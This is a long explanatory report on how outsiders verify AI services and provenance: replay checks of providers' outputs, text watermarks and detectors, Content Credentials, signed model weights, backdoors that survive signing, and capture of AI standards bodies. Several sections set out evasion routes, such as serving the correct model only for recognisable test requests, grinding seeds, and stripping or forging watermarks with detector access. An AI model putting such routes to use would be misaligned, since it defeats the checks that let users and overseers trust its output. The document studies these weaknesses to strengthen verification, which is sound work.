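Karvonen and colleagues published Token-DiFR ("token divergence from reference") in November 2025. It relies on the Gumbel-max rule, under which the logits, settings and seed determine each token. A provider that shares its seed has very little freedom in which tokens it outputs, because only rounding differences can legitimately explain a token that the checker did not expect.

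The checker gives the prompt and the provider's complete answer to a trusted copy of the model, which computes the logits at every position in one pass. This is cheaper than writing the answer again one token at a time. The checker then recreates the random noise from the seed. If v is the token the checker would have picked and c is the one the provider returned, the score is

score = (ℓᵥ + T × gᵥ) − (ℓ꜀ + T × g꜀)

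where ℓ is a token's logit, g is its noise and T is the temperature. The score is zero when the tokens match. Otherwise, it measures how far the provider's token fell short of winning. If top-k or top-p should have excluded the provider's token, the score would be infinite, so the checker caps all scores at a chosen maximum.

In the earlier example, tokens A, B and C had logits 2, 1 and 0, and the seed gave them noise of −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37. At T = 1 their totals are 1.81, 2.50 and 0.37, so the checker expects B. Here are four things a provider might have done:

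| What the provider ran | Token returned | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The correct model and settings | B | 0 |
| A slightly altered model, with logits 2.1, 0.9 and 0 | B | 0 |
| A more heavily altered model, with logits 2.4, 0.6 and 0 | A | 2.50 − 1.81 = 0.69 |
| The correct model at T = 0.5 | A | 0.69 |

The checker therefore learns little from one token, because the slightly altered model passes and the last two providers get the same score for different reasons. The checker has to average the scores of many tokens and compare that average with scores from honest runs.

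### How well replay works

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with 8 billion to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens for each setup. They measured accuracy by the probability that a faulty batch of tokens scores higher than an honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. These are the results for the hardest of the three models, Qwen3-30B-A3B:

| Fault | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
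|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored results for earlier tokens compressed to 8 bits | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

The method detected 4-bit compression within 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text. A checker who wants very few false alarms needs somewhat more text. When the researchers counted only thresholds that wrongly flag fewer than 1% of honest batches, the detection score fell to 0.977 at 300 tokens and reached 1.000 at 1,000 tokens.

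The paper states that over 98% of tokens match between an honest provider and the checker, which was true of most setups but not all. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, 97% matched when the provider used an older kind of graphics processor, and 95% when it used different software from the checker. Most tokens also matched in dishonest setups, because many words in a text are easy to predict. The 4-bit version matched on 93% of tokens, and a run with the wrong seed matched on 85%.

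The honest setup with different software therefore looked worse than the reference software with compressed stored results, which matched on 96% of tokens. The researchers left that honest setup out of their main results for this model. They argue that users must decide for themselves whether such a difference is acceptable. Small faults become harder to detect as a checker accepts more variation as honest. When the provider and checker used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the change in temperature.

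The researchers also simulated a rare sampling fault, somewhat like Anthropic's compiler error. For 1% of tokens, the sampler ignored the probabilities and picked at random from the top 2 or top 32 candidates. On the hardest model, the average score did not detect the top-2 version, because there were too few bad tokens to shift the average noticeably. When the researchers counted only the largest deviations, 10,000 tokens were enough to detect it perfectly. A company could run the same check on its own traffic, even if it keeps its model secret.

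In November 2025, the researchers tried the method on five commercial services that ran Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They set the temperature to zero, which removes the random draw, so they did not need a seed. Groq's results were close to those of an uncompressed model, and Silicon Flow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised. Results from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explained much of the difference in their results. As in Moonshot's tests, a high score showed that a provider was running something different, but not that it was cheating or giving worse answers.

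Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues use the same replay idea to detect a compromised server that leaks a model's weights through its answers.

### What the checker has to trust

Replay requires the model's weights. Customers of closed models such as Claude don't have them, so they have to rely on the company or on an auditor the company gives access to.

The checker also needs a correct reference implementation. If the reference has the same fault as the provider's software, the tokens will match and the check will pass. The reference must also copy the provider's sampling method exactly. Many providers speed up their service with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Karvonen and colleagues outline a way to check speculative decoding but have not tested it.

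Finally, the provider must not be able to choose the seed freely. Otherwise, it could try many seeds and keep the one whose answer it preferred, and that answer would still match the seed. The NSA had the same kind of freedom when it supplied Dual EC's points without showing how it chose them. The customer can remove this freedom by choosing the seed, as vLLM already allows, or the provider can commit to a seed before it sees the request. Song's proofs explicitly exclude the case where a provider keeps trying new values for its own share of the randomness.

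Checks at temperature zero don't depend on a random seed, but a dishonest provider could run the right model only for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest. Eddie Tipton's lottery code evaded testers in much the same way. A check is harder to evade if the provider cannot tell it apart from ordinary use.

Even a perfect check cannot show that the model is safe. If the published weights contain a backdoor, so does the reference copy, and a provider that runs those weights passes the check. Reading the weights may not help, because researchers have proved that a backdoor can be undetectable in some simple models. The official tests for Dual EC had the same limit, because a faithful implementation would pass them even if the standard contained a backdoor.

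### Faults outside the inference layer

A model can also run exactly as promised inside a product that has gotten worse. In April 2026, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described three changes that had affected Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code and two related products. The company said its inference layer was unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the amount of reasoning that Claude Code used by default, because long waits made the program appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April after users complained. On 26 March, it introduced a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. But a bug made the program delete reasoning at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made Claude worse at programming,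 and it removed the instruction on 20 April.

The deletion bug passed several reviews by people and software, as well as automated tests and use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated display change hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. Once the company began looking for the cause, it took more than a week to find. The instruction to be brief had also passed weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

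Token-DiFR would not have caught any of this. The model received a shorter history or a different instruction and responded to it correctly, so a reference copy given the same input would have produced matching output. In Song's system, the provider also commits to its hidden prompts and reasoning settings, so customers could see that these had changed. Customers would still have to run their own tests to learn whether the change had made the answers worse.

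Sometimes a provider promises a service that uses more than one model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered some of the requests that Fable 5 refused. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators therefore compared Fable 5 with other models on tasks it had completed alone and on tasks to which Opus 4.8 had contributed. Fable 5 ranked highest on the questions it answered itself, but its ranking dropped significantly when evaluators counted refusals as failures. To check such a service, an auditor needs to know the weights of both models and the rule for switching between them.

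## What do watermarks, content credentials and signed models ask people to trust?

A customer checking a provider knows which model the provider was supposed to use, but someone who comes across a text or picture online usually doesn't know whether an AI made it. The provenance layer is meant to show this, either by hiding a pattern in the output or by attaching a signed record to the file.

### Choosing words with a secret key

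A text watermark changes where the sampler gets its random numbers, without adding hidden characters to the text. For each new token, the software computes a seed from a secret key and the last few tokens. Anyone with the key can later recompute the seeds and check whether the words in a text fit them.

Google uses a watermark of this kind, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini chatbot. Dathathri, See and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe it in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024). Claude's watermark is a version of the same method, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026).

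In Dathathri and colleagues' experiments, SynthID-Text computes each seed from the key and the previous four tokens. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1, as if by coin toss. The sampler draws two candidates using the model's normal probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, or picks one at random if they tie. The full method, tournament sampling, usually has 30 rounds with new scores in each.

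Take the three tokens from the earlier example, with probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. If A scores 0 and the others score 1, a single round picks A only when both candidates are A, which happens 0.665² = 44.2% of the time. The opposite scores favour A:

| Token | Model's probability | A scores 0, B and C score 1 | A scores 1, B and C score 0 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66.5% | 44.2% | 88.8% | 66.5% |
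| B | 24.5% | 40.8% | 8.2% | 24.5% |
| C | 9.0% | 15.0% | 3.0% | 9.0% |

The key influences each choice, but over all possible scores the influences cancel out. Dathathri and colleagues call this property non-distortion.

A program can detect the watermark without the model by recomputing the scores of the tokens in a text and averaging them. Ordinary text averages about 0.5. If every choice were as open as the one above, text marked with a single round would average 0.62. Over 100 tokens, the average for ordinary text has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the marked text would be only 2.4 standard deviations above the ordinary average. Over 400 tokens, it would be 4.9 standard deviations above.

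The watermark is weak where the model has little choice of next word. If one token has a probability of 99%, the expected score is only 0.505, and the detector needs about 600 times as much text for the same confidence. Anthropic's example is the phrase "Isaac Newton's *Principia*", after which the next word has to be "Mathematica". Code and lightly corrected human writing also carry little of the watermark. Dathathri and colleagues note that more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, which makes their text harder to watermark.

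Google tested the watermark's effect on quality by comparing users' ratings of about 20 million Gemini responses with and without it. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and the share of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and both slightly favoured the watermarked model. In a smaller test with 3,000 questions, people who compared answers side by side had no significant preference. The watermark slowed one model by 0.57%.

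This is good evidence that users don't notice a drop in the quality of single answers. But the method makes different answers to the same prompt somewhat more alike, and people who rate one answer at a time would not see that.

### What "undetectable" means

Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir gave a stricter definition in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023). Let D be any efficient program that can send prompts to a model, choosing each one after seeing the earlier answers. D then returns 1 or 0. The watermark is undetectable if

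|Pr[D = 1 with the watermarked model] − Pr[D = 1 with the ordinary model]|

is negligible for every D that lacks the key. Cryptographers define a secure PRNG in the same way, except that there D reads a string instead of questioning a model.

SynthID-Text offers a weaker guarantee. In its standard configuration, a single response has the right distribution when averaged over all possible keys. But a provider uses the same key for many responses, and with the same key, the same four tokens produce the same seed, so someone who compared many responses could notice that they vary less than they should.

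Christ, Gunn and Zamir avoid this repetition by using ordinary random numbers to choose the first words of each answer. Once the opening has enough entropy that another answer is unlikely to share it, their method computes the later seeds from the opening and the key. Short or predictable answers therefore carry no watermark, and editing can destroy a watermark by breaking up the passage the detector needs.

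An undetectable watermark resembles Dual EC in that the output looks normal to everyone except the key holder. But the watermark's key only helps to show where a text came from, while Dual EC's trapdoor key could expose users' secrets. A company can also announce its watermark without making it less useful, whereas a publicly known backdoor drives users away.

The two are more alike in what users cannot check. Anthropic says that its watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, organisation or conversation. But *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) presents watermarks that do identify individual users. If a provider secretly gave each customer a different undetectable watermark, customers could not tell from the text. There is no evidence that any provider does this, but ruling it out would require access to the provider's sampler and keys.

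### Who has to mark content, and who can check it

The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark the text, images, audio and video their AI systems generate, so that software can recognise the output. According to the European Commission, this rule has applied since 2 August 2026, though systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

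The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes how companies can comply. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show that their own methods are adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them.

The code normally requires both a watermark and signed metadata, which is information stored in the file alongside the content, for images, audio and video. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. The code requires one for plain text longer than 200 tokens but exempts very short text. According to the code, the watermark may be less reliable in shorter passages above the 200-token threshold than in very long text.

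This affects who can run the detector. Companies must generally offer free detection, and must offer it to the general public if the public may see the content. But the code lets them restrict text detectors to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, until more reliable methods are available. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the company's text detector is in private preview for such organisations and for some businesses that need it to comply with the law. Ball (2026) objects in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that most people who encounter marked content do not have access to the detectors.

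Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. Even so, some older Claude models may not mark text reliably if a customer changes the temperature, top-k or top-p. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer also controls the sampler and can leave the watermark out.

A positive watermark test does not show that an AI was the author. Anthropic says the test cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Claude's translations also carry the watermark, because Claude chose every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that companies' press releases could carry an AI signature even when people drafted them and Claude only tidied or translated them.

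Detectors can also raise false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 unmarked texts, a university that tests 10,000 essays written without AI should expect about ten to be flagged. The students who wrote them could not repeat the test themselves if only verified experts had access to the detector.

SynthID-Text uses the same key to mark text and to detect the mark, so a company cannot give everyone the complete detector without also letting them forge its watermark. Someone with a leaked key could make text appear to come from Claude or Gemini when it didn't, or remove the watermark with fewer changes than they would need without the key.

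The provider could switch to a new key, but it would still need the old one to recognise older texts. The code requires any replacement detector to find marks in existing content. After a leak, a match with the old key would be good evidence only if someone could show that the text was older than the leak.

### Watermarks that anyone can check

Public-key cryptography could let anyone check a watermark that only the provider can make. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scheme in which the provider uses a private key to embed a digital signature in the choice of words, and publishes a second key for verifying it.

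The weakness is how much text this takes. The scheme needs blocks of ℓ tokens, each with enough min-entropy that nobody can guess it, and a signature of s bits. According to *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, its guarantee against editing requires an intact run of

2ℓ(1 + s) tokens

If each token had 2 bits of min-entropy, a block would need 64 tokens to reach 128 bits. With a 384-bit signature, the run would be 2 × 64 × 385 = 49,280 tokens, much longer than most chatbot answers.

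Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), of Meta and the University of Maryland, conclude in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* that no cryptographic scheme is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once. They also measured how much a public detector for an ordinary watermark would help an attacker. They tested four watermarks on text from an open model, and these are the success rates for attacks that rephrased the text:

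| What the attacker could see | Watermark removed | Watermark forged |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 70–95% | At most 0.4% |
| A yes-or-no answer | 81–99% | At most 1.1% |
| A score for every token | 99.5–100% | 6–79% |

The usual argument for keeping detectors private is therefore strong when a detector reveals token scores, but much weaker when it answers only yes or no. Secrecy also does little to stop people from removing watermarks, since they can usually do so by rephrasing the text, without using the detector. A provider could also limit misuse by capping how many texts each person can submit. The researchers tested their own versions of the watermarks, so the percentages may not apply to Google's or Anthropic's systems.

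Milis and colleagues also propose a compromise in which the provider marks each text with two keys, publishes a detector for one and keeps the other private. In an untouched text, the evidence for both keys should be about equally strong. Someone who uses the public detector to forge or remove the watermark mainly changes the evidence for the public key, and the provider can look for the resulting imbalance.

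The private check caught many attacks, but not all. In one test, attackers who could see the public token scores and allowed for the private check still got 44.7% of their forgeries past it. The abstract's claim that tampering "stays detectable" is therefore too strong, though the conclusion includes the caveat that careful attackers do better.

### Content credentials

A file can carry a signed record that anyone can check without a secret key. The most widely used format is C2PA, named after the group that writes it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Camera makers, photo-editing programs and AI companies use C2PA records, which are called Content Credentials.

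The camera or program records how it made or changed the file, adds a hash of the content, and signs the record with a private key. It also includes a certificate from a certificate authority, as a secure website does. To check the file, a program:

1. recomputes the hash to see whether the content has changed
2. verifies the signature
3. confirms that the certificate comes from an authority on a published trust list
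4. checks that nobody has revoked the certificate

Because none of this requires a secret, Anthropic can offer a public checker for files while restricting its text detector. But taking a screenshot or saving the file in another format can remove credentials, so a missing credential is almost no evidence of where a picture came from. This is partly why the EU code also requires a watermark. IPTC, a standards body for news media, expects its detection rules to help fact-checkers, who currently have to upload a picture to each AI company's site.

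A valid credential shows that someone with the private key signed this exact file, but not that the information in the credential is true. People have to trust the signer to keep the key secret and to sign only what it should. They also have to trust the certificate authority, whoever decides which authorities belong on the trusted list, and the random number generator that made the key, because a key from a predictable generator can be guessed.

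Signing can fail even when the cryptography works, as Nikon's experience shows. On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) announced an update that let its Z6III camera sign photographs. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found that an existing camera function could import an outside image, which the camera then signed as its own. He later got it to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* points out that he bypassed the encryption without having to crack it.

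Nikon suspended the service in September and said it would invalidate every certificate it had issued for the cameras. The flaw had been there from the start, so Nikon could not pick a date before which signatures were reliable. Photographers who had used the feature honestly therefore lost their proof of origin too.

Even this did not fully solve the problem. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), cameras that had not reconnected to Nikon's online service could keep signing pictures. The available checking tools also accepted those pictures, because by default they skipped the fourth step above, checking for revoked certificates. When Horshack made a tool perform that step, it rejected his fakes. Most browsers had the same weakness at the time of the Debian bug.

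Horshack thought Nikon had done all it could, since other people maintained the checking tools. The service was still disabled in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* describes a system that signs each picture and can also make a false record harder to produce by checking that the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject and not a flat image on a screen.

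### What a signature on a model proves

A company that publishes a model's weights can sign them much as a camera signs a photograph. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that computes a hash of each file in the model and signs a list of the hashes. If anyone later changes a single weight, the hash of that file no longer matches the one in the list.

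The signer can use either a long-term key or a short-lived certificate tied to an email address or an automated build system. If the signer uses a short-lived certificate, the tool also records the signature in a public log. A company that monitors the log can notice signatures made in its name without permission.

The signature proves which key holder released the files and that nobody has altered them since. Checking it would expose someone who downloaded a model, edited its weights to add a backdoor and passed it off as the original, but not a backdoor that was already there when the company signed. Juniper's firmware, for example, was altered before Juniper signed it, so a customer who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong.

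A signature also doesn't show how the company trained the model, what data it used, or whether an online service runs the signed weights.

Build records can fill part of this gap. A build record is a signed statement of what went into a piece of software and which system produced it. For a model, it might list hashes of the training data and code, the settings, the seeds and the starting weights. An investigator could then find every model affected by a particular faulty dataset or altered program. But the record is only as trustworthy as the system that writes it, because an intruder who controls that system can change the model and record a normal run.

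### Why outsiders cannot simply rebuild a model

With ordinary software, people can use reproducible builds to avoid relying on the builder's word. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, tools and instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical program. Several organisations can build the program separately and compare hashes. If an intruder tampers with one organisation's build system, the hash of its program will differ from the others and reveal the tampering.

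Debian's developers have worked on reproducible builds since 2013, and most Debian packages are now reproducible. They had to remove many small differences between builds, such as the build time or the order in which a computer lists its files. At Juniper, reproducible builds would have helped only if the hackers changed Q on the release server and not in the source code.

Large AI models are much harder to reproduce for several reasons:

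- **Rounding:** The rounding differences that can change a model's answers also occur in training. There, each step starts from the result of the last, so small differences can grow. If a difference of one part in ten million doubled every hundred steps, it would be as large as the number itself after about 2,300 steps.
- **Interruptions:** Chips fail during long runs, and engineers restart the work on other machines or change the settings partway through. Someone repeating the run would have to copy all of this.
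- **Data:** Companies often cannot or will not share their training data, and web pages they collected may have changed or disappeared.
- **Cost:** Repeating the run costs roughly as much as the original, which few outsiders can afford.

An auditor can instead repeat parts of a training run. Developers regularly save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. The auditor starts from one checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint, within an agreed rounding error.

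As with Song's proofs, checking a random sample can miss tampering that affects only a small part of the work. If the auditor repeats 50 of a run's 1,000 sections and the trainer tampered with 10, the auditor has about a 40% chance of repeating at least one tampered section. A small enough change could also fall within the rounding allowance and go undetected.

If a dishonest trainer supplied the random numbers with the build record, even a full rebuild of the model would only reproduce a backdoor like the one Goldwasser and colleagues describe.

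## Could AI standards be captured in the same way?

Committees in Europe and elsewhere are writing technical standards that companies will use to show that their AI systems are safe and lawful. Standards capture happens when a party controls a standard's content and has interests that conflict with those of its users. The history of Dual EC suggests four conditions that make capture easier, and outsiders can check for each of them:

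- Readers cannot find out who wrote the standard. NIST did not name the NSA as the source of Dual EC.
- The authors do not explain an important choice. The NSA never showed how it generated P and Q.
- Independent experts cannot see the drafts, or the committee can ignore their objections.
- Certification or purchasing rules favour one option. Companies could certify Dual EC only with the NSA's points.

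A standards body can meet all four conditions without anyone having abused them.

### Who writes Europe's AI standards

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in education, employment and the courts, but leaves most of the technical detail to two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, does not publish a list of its members. A code of conduct forbids participants from revealing the names or employers of others who attend meetings.

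Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) tried to fill this gap. The group, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who appeared to be involved in JTC 21. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and only 13 from civil society.

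The European Commission says the committee has more than 200 members, so the study missed at least 57 people. If there were exactly 200 members, the true share from corporations and consultancies could be anywhere between 39% and 68%. The group sees no reason to suspect a bias in who reports their membership online, but consultants looking for clients have more reason than most to advertise it. Still, the few national committees that publish their membership show a similar pattern. Two of the UK committee's 89 members come from civil society, and 30 of the Dutch committee's 52 members come from industry.

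National delegations vote on the drafts. The EU funds four organisations to represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment, but they have no vote. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert described hearing people from seven countries make very similar arguments, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly head at least three delegations, though they must present the position their national committee agreed on.

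Money also affects who can take part. Experts usually pay their own travel costs, and one participant from a non-profit waited nine months for access to documents. Consultants do not have to name the clients who pay them, and this is the closest parallel to the NSA's unnamed role in Dual EC.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The European Commission confirmed in its reply that the department responsible held no documents showing the experts' affiliations and did not receive the committee's minutes directly. It therefore had no records to check for conflicts of interest. But seven of its officials attend as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen reviewed all the drafts. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency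 and accountability*, 2026). That finding concerns the Commission's conduct and does not mean the committee is balanced.

### Definitions instead of constants

AI standards contain few numbers like P and Q, but the choice of a definition can matter just as much. Many European standards start from texts by two worldwide bodies, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose joint AI committee is SC 42. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that more than a third of the standards under development at JTC 21 closely resembled ISO/IEC texts. Seven of those texts had a named editor, and six of those editors represented companies. A vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42.

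One of these texts, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. It treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights. An expert who sat on both committees said that ISO/IEC's definition would have let companies balance people's rights against profit, and that nobody at SC 42 had challenged it until JTC 21 considered using it to support a law.

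JTC 21's experts decided to go through the standard line by line and depart from it where necessary. The dispute delayed their work on quality management by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that large companies wanted such delays.

The committee could catch this problem because anyone who read the definition could work out what it allowed, which was not true of Q.

### Late drafts with legal force

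For a long time, outsiders had little chance to read the European drafts. According to the UK's AI Standards Hub, they needed access to committee meetings or had to piece together fragments of minutes and work programmes to get a clear picture. This became easier once the committee began publishing its first drafts for comment.

The work was also running late. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* announced that a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be ready by the last quarter of 2026. This saves time, but it also gives more control to people who were already influential. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter about AI standards, points out that legislators asked for standards in areas where no state of the art exists. Reviewers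 in those areas have no established practice to compare a draft with.

The finished standards will have considerable legal force. If the Commission approves one and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Companies may comply in other ways, but they then have to prove it. Of the four conditions, this is the one that JTC 21 meets most clearly. However, a member state or the European Parliament can object to a published standard, and the Commission can then withdraw its reference. NIST had no such procedure when Shumow and Ferguson described the backdoor in 2007.

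### The US centre and the C2PA coalition

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests AI models and helps industry develop voluntary standards. In June 2025, the Commerce Department gave the centre its current name and mission and told it to develop test methods with other agencies, including the intelligence community. NIST's rule about acknowledging NSA contributions was introduced for cryptography, so it may not cover AI tests. Some of CAISI's tests concern cyberattacks and biological weapons, which gives it a good reason to withhold details, but withholding them makes outside review harder.

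C2PA, the coalition behind Content Credentials, is more open. It names its members, who include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, and anyone can read its specification for free. Its trust list is the nearest equivalent to Dual EC's points, but the list is public, so outsiders can question any entry.

| Body | Are the authors known? | Are important choices explained? | Can outsiders review the work? | Do rules favour its standards? |
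|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | No public list of members | Partly, as some definitions come from ISO/IEC | Yes, but late in the process | Yes, through the AI Act |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | Some editors and officers | The definition of risk went unchallenged | Mainly through national bodies | Indirectly, when Europe adopts its texts |
| CAISI | The agency is, but not every contributor | Not fully for security tests | Partly | Only if a law or contract requires them |
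| C2PA | Yes, members are public | The trust list is public | Yes | Indirectly, through the EU's marking code |

### Commercial influence and secret sabotage

Corporate Europe Observatory documents commercial influence. Companies want standards that resemble their existing practices, because such standards are cheaper to follow. Nobody has published comparable evidence that someone secretly weakened an AI standard. The group found several JTC 21 experts who had worked on AI for armed forces, intelligence services or security contractors. But Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the committee, could not recall "a single instance" in which a military agenda had been apparent.

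Companies also have knowledge that the committees need. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry's majority was "a functional feature" of highly technical standards, and that civil society had more experts here than in other areas of product safety. This is reasonable, because the people who build AI systems often know best how those systems fail. But NIST also relied on the NSA for its expertise and could not check the agency's advice, so the argument depends largely on whether the Commission's own reviewers can check the companies' advice.

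A saboteur would find few places to hide a mathematical trapdoor in an AI standard, because rules about keeping records or managing risk have no constants to choose. The saboteur could much more easily write a test so vague that almost any system passes. Hallensleben said that standards tend to prescribe a process instead of an outcome, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties warned that a company could "tick all the boxes" and still cause harm.

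Suppose a standard tells companies to check whether their system makes significantly more errors for one group of people than for another, but does not specify how many people to test. A system wrongly rejects 10% of one group and 5% of the other. With 50 people from each group, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.10 × 0.90/50 + 0.05 × 0.95/50) ≈ 0.052

With 50 people from each group, the true difference of 0.05 is less than one standard error, so an ordinary test at the 5% level would detect it only about one time in six. With 2,000 from each group, the difference is about six standard errors, and the test would almost never miss it. A company could follow the vague standard honestly, test only 50 people per group and find no difference. Nobody would need a secret key, and a committee could leave out the sample size for innocent reasons.

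The randomness standards that Dahiya and colleagues want for machine learning would specify sample sizes, which would make them harder to pass by accident. If they also fixed seeds or test data, the people writing the standards would have to show how they chose them, as the NSA should have done with Q.

### An argument in public

The IETF does most of its work on public mailing lists that anyone can join. In 2025 and 2026, participants argued there about how TLS should protect traffic from future quantum computers. The disputed proposal describes how to use only ML-KEM, a method NIST standardised for this purpose in August 2024. Browsers and servers can instead combine ML-KEM with a conventional elliptic-curve method, so that an attacker has to break both.

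Opponents worry that someone will find a flaw in ML-KEM, though they do not claim that it is already broken. With such a flaw, an eavesdropper could read every connection recorded since people began to rely on ML-KEM. Bernstein (2026) argues that dropping the conventional method takes this risk for almost no benefit, because keeping it has "negligible extra cost".

Supporters reply that nobody has to use the new option. *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* (Dukhovni, 2026) describes it as a stable specification for people who choose ML-KEM alone, published without a recommendation. Some supporters add that once a quantum computer can break the conventional method, only ML-KEM will protect traffic recorded earlier anyway. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the standards groups for mobile networks and Wi-Fi wanted a document to refer to,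 and that some government purchasing rules call for ML-KEM alone.

The working group's chairs found no consensus in December 2025. By Bernstein's count, 22 people objected in a second round in February 2026. After a third round, the chairs declared rough consensus on 19 July, putting support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with proven expertise. Fabiana Da Pieve, a European Commission official who had objected in February, asked how the chairs had weighed the responses. Co-chair Joseph Salowey replied that the chairs did not intend to release a more detailed analysis.

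Gutmann (2026), a cryptographer in the same discussion as Dukhovni, thought both sides had tried to stack the vote. Ivezic, who advises companies on quantum security, finds the group's decision defensible but criticises the chairs for publishing a fraction that nobody else could reproduce. The IETF's steering group had the final decision and invited comments until 13 August.

The dispute also led to a new warning about random numbers, which cites Checkoway and colleagues' work on Dual EC in TLS. Jacob Appelbaum had pointed out that ML-KEM lets the other party to a connection see raw output from the sender's generator. In the original design of ML-KEM, the sender hashed this output first. NIST removed that step because its rules already required an approved generator, a category that once included Dual EC.

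Another participant on the mailing list replied that using ML-KEM alone created no special leak, since TLS already sends other random values unencrypted. The combined method uses ML-KEM in the same way, so the possible leak is no reason to prefer either option.

Anyone could read these arguments and see who made them, which was not true of Dual EC. But participants still had to trust the chairs' judgement of who counted as an expert.

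### HAWK

HAWK was a digital signature method that its designers hoped would resist quantum computers. NIST (2026) chose it in May as one of nine candidates for a third round of evaluation. NIST had warned that HAWK rested on "relatively novel security assumptions" and had repeatedly encouraged cryptographers to attack the candidates.

On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on HAWK by the model Claude Mythos Preview. The model worked mostly on its own for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, supervised by one researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. It found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's underlying lattice. This reduced the expected work of breaking a small version, HAWK-256, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

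The larger versions of HAWK are still impractical to break, but restoring their intended security would have meant doubling the key size and losing most of HAWK's advantage over its rivals. The designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the public announcement, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company newsletter. They had known about the attack since June, so they had much longer than 17 hours to evaluate it.

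NIST took six years to act on the public warning about Dual EC. HAWK was easier to abandon because no product depended on it. The attack on HAWK was also easier to confirm because anyone could run it on the small version, whereas demonstrating an attack on Dual EC's official points required the trapdoor key.

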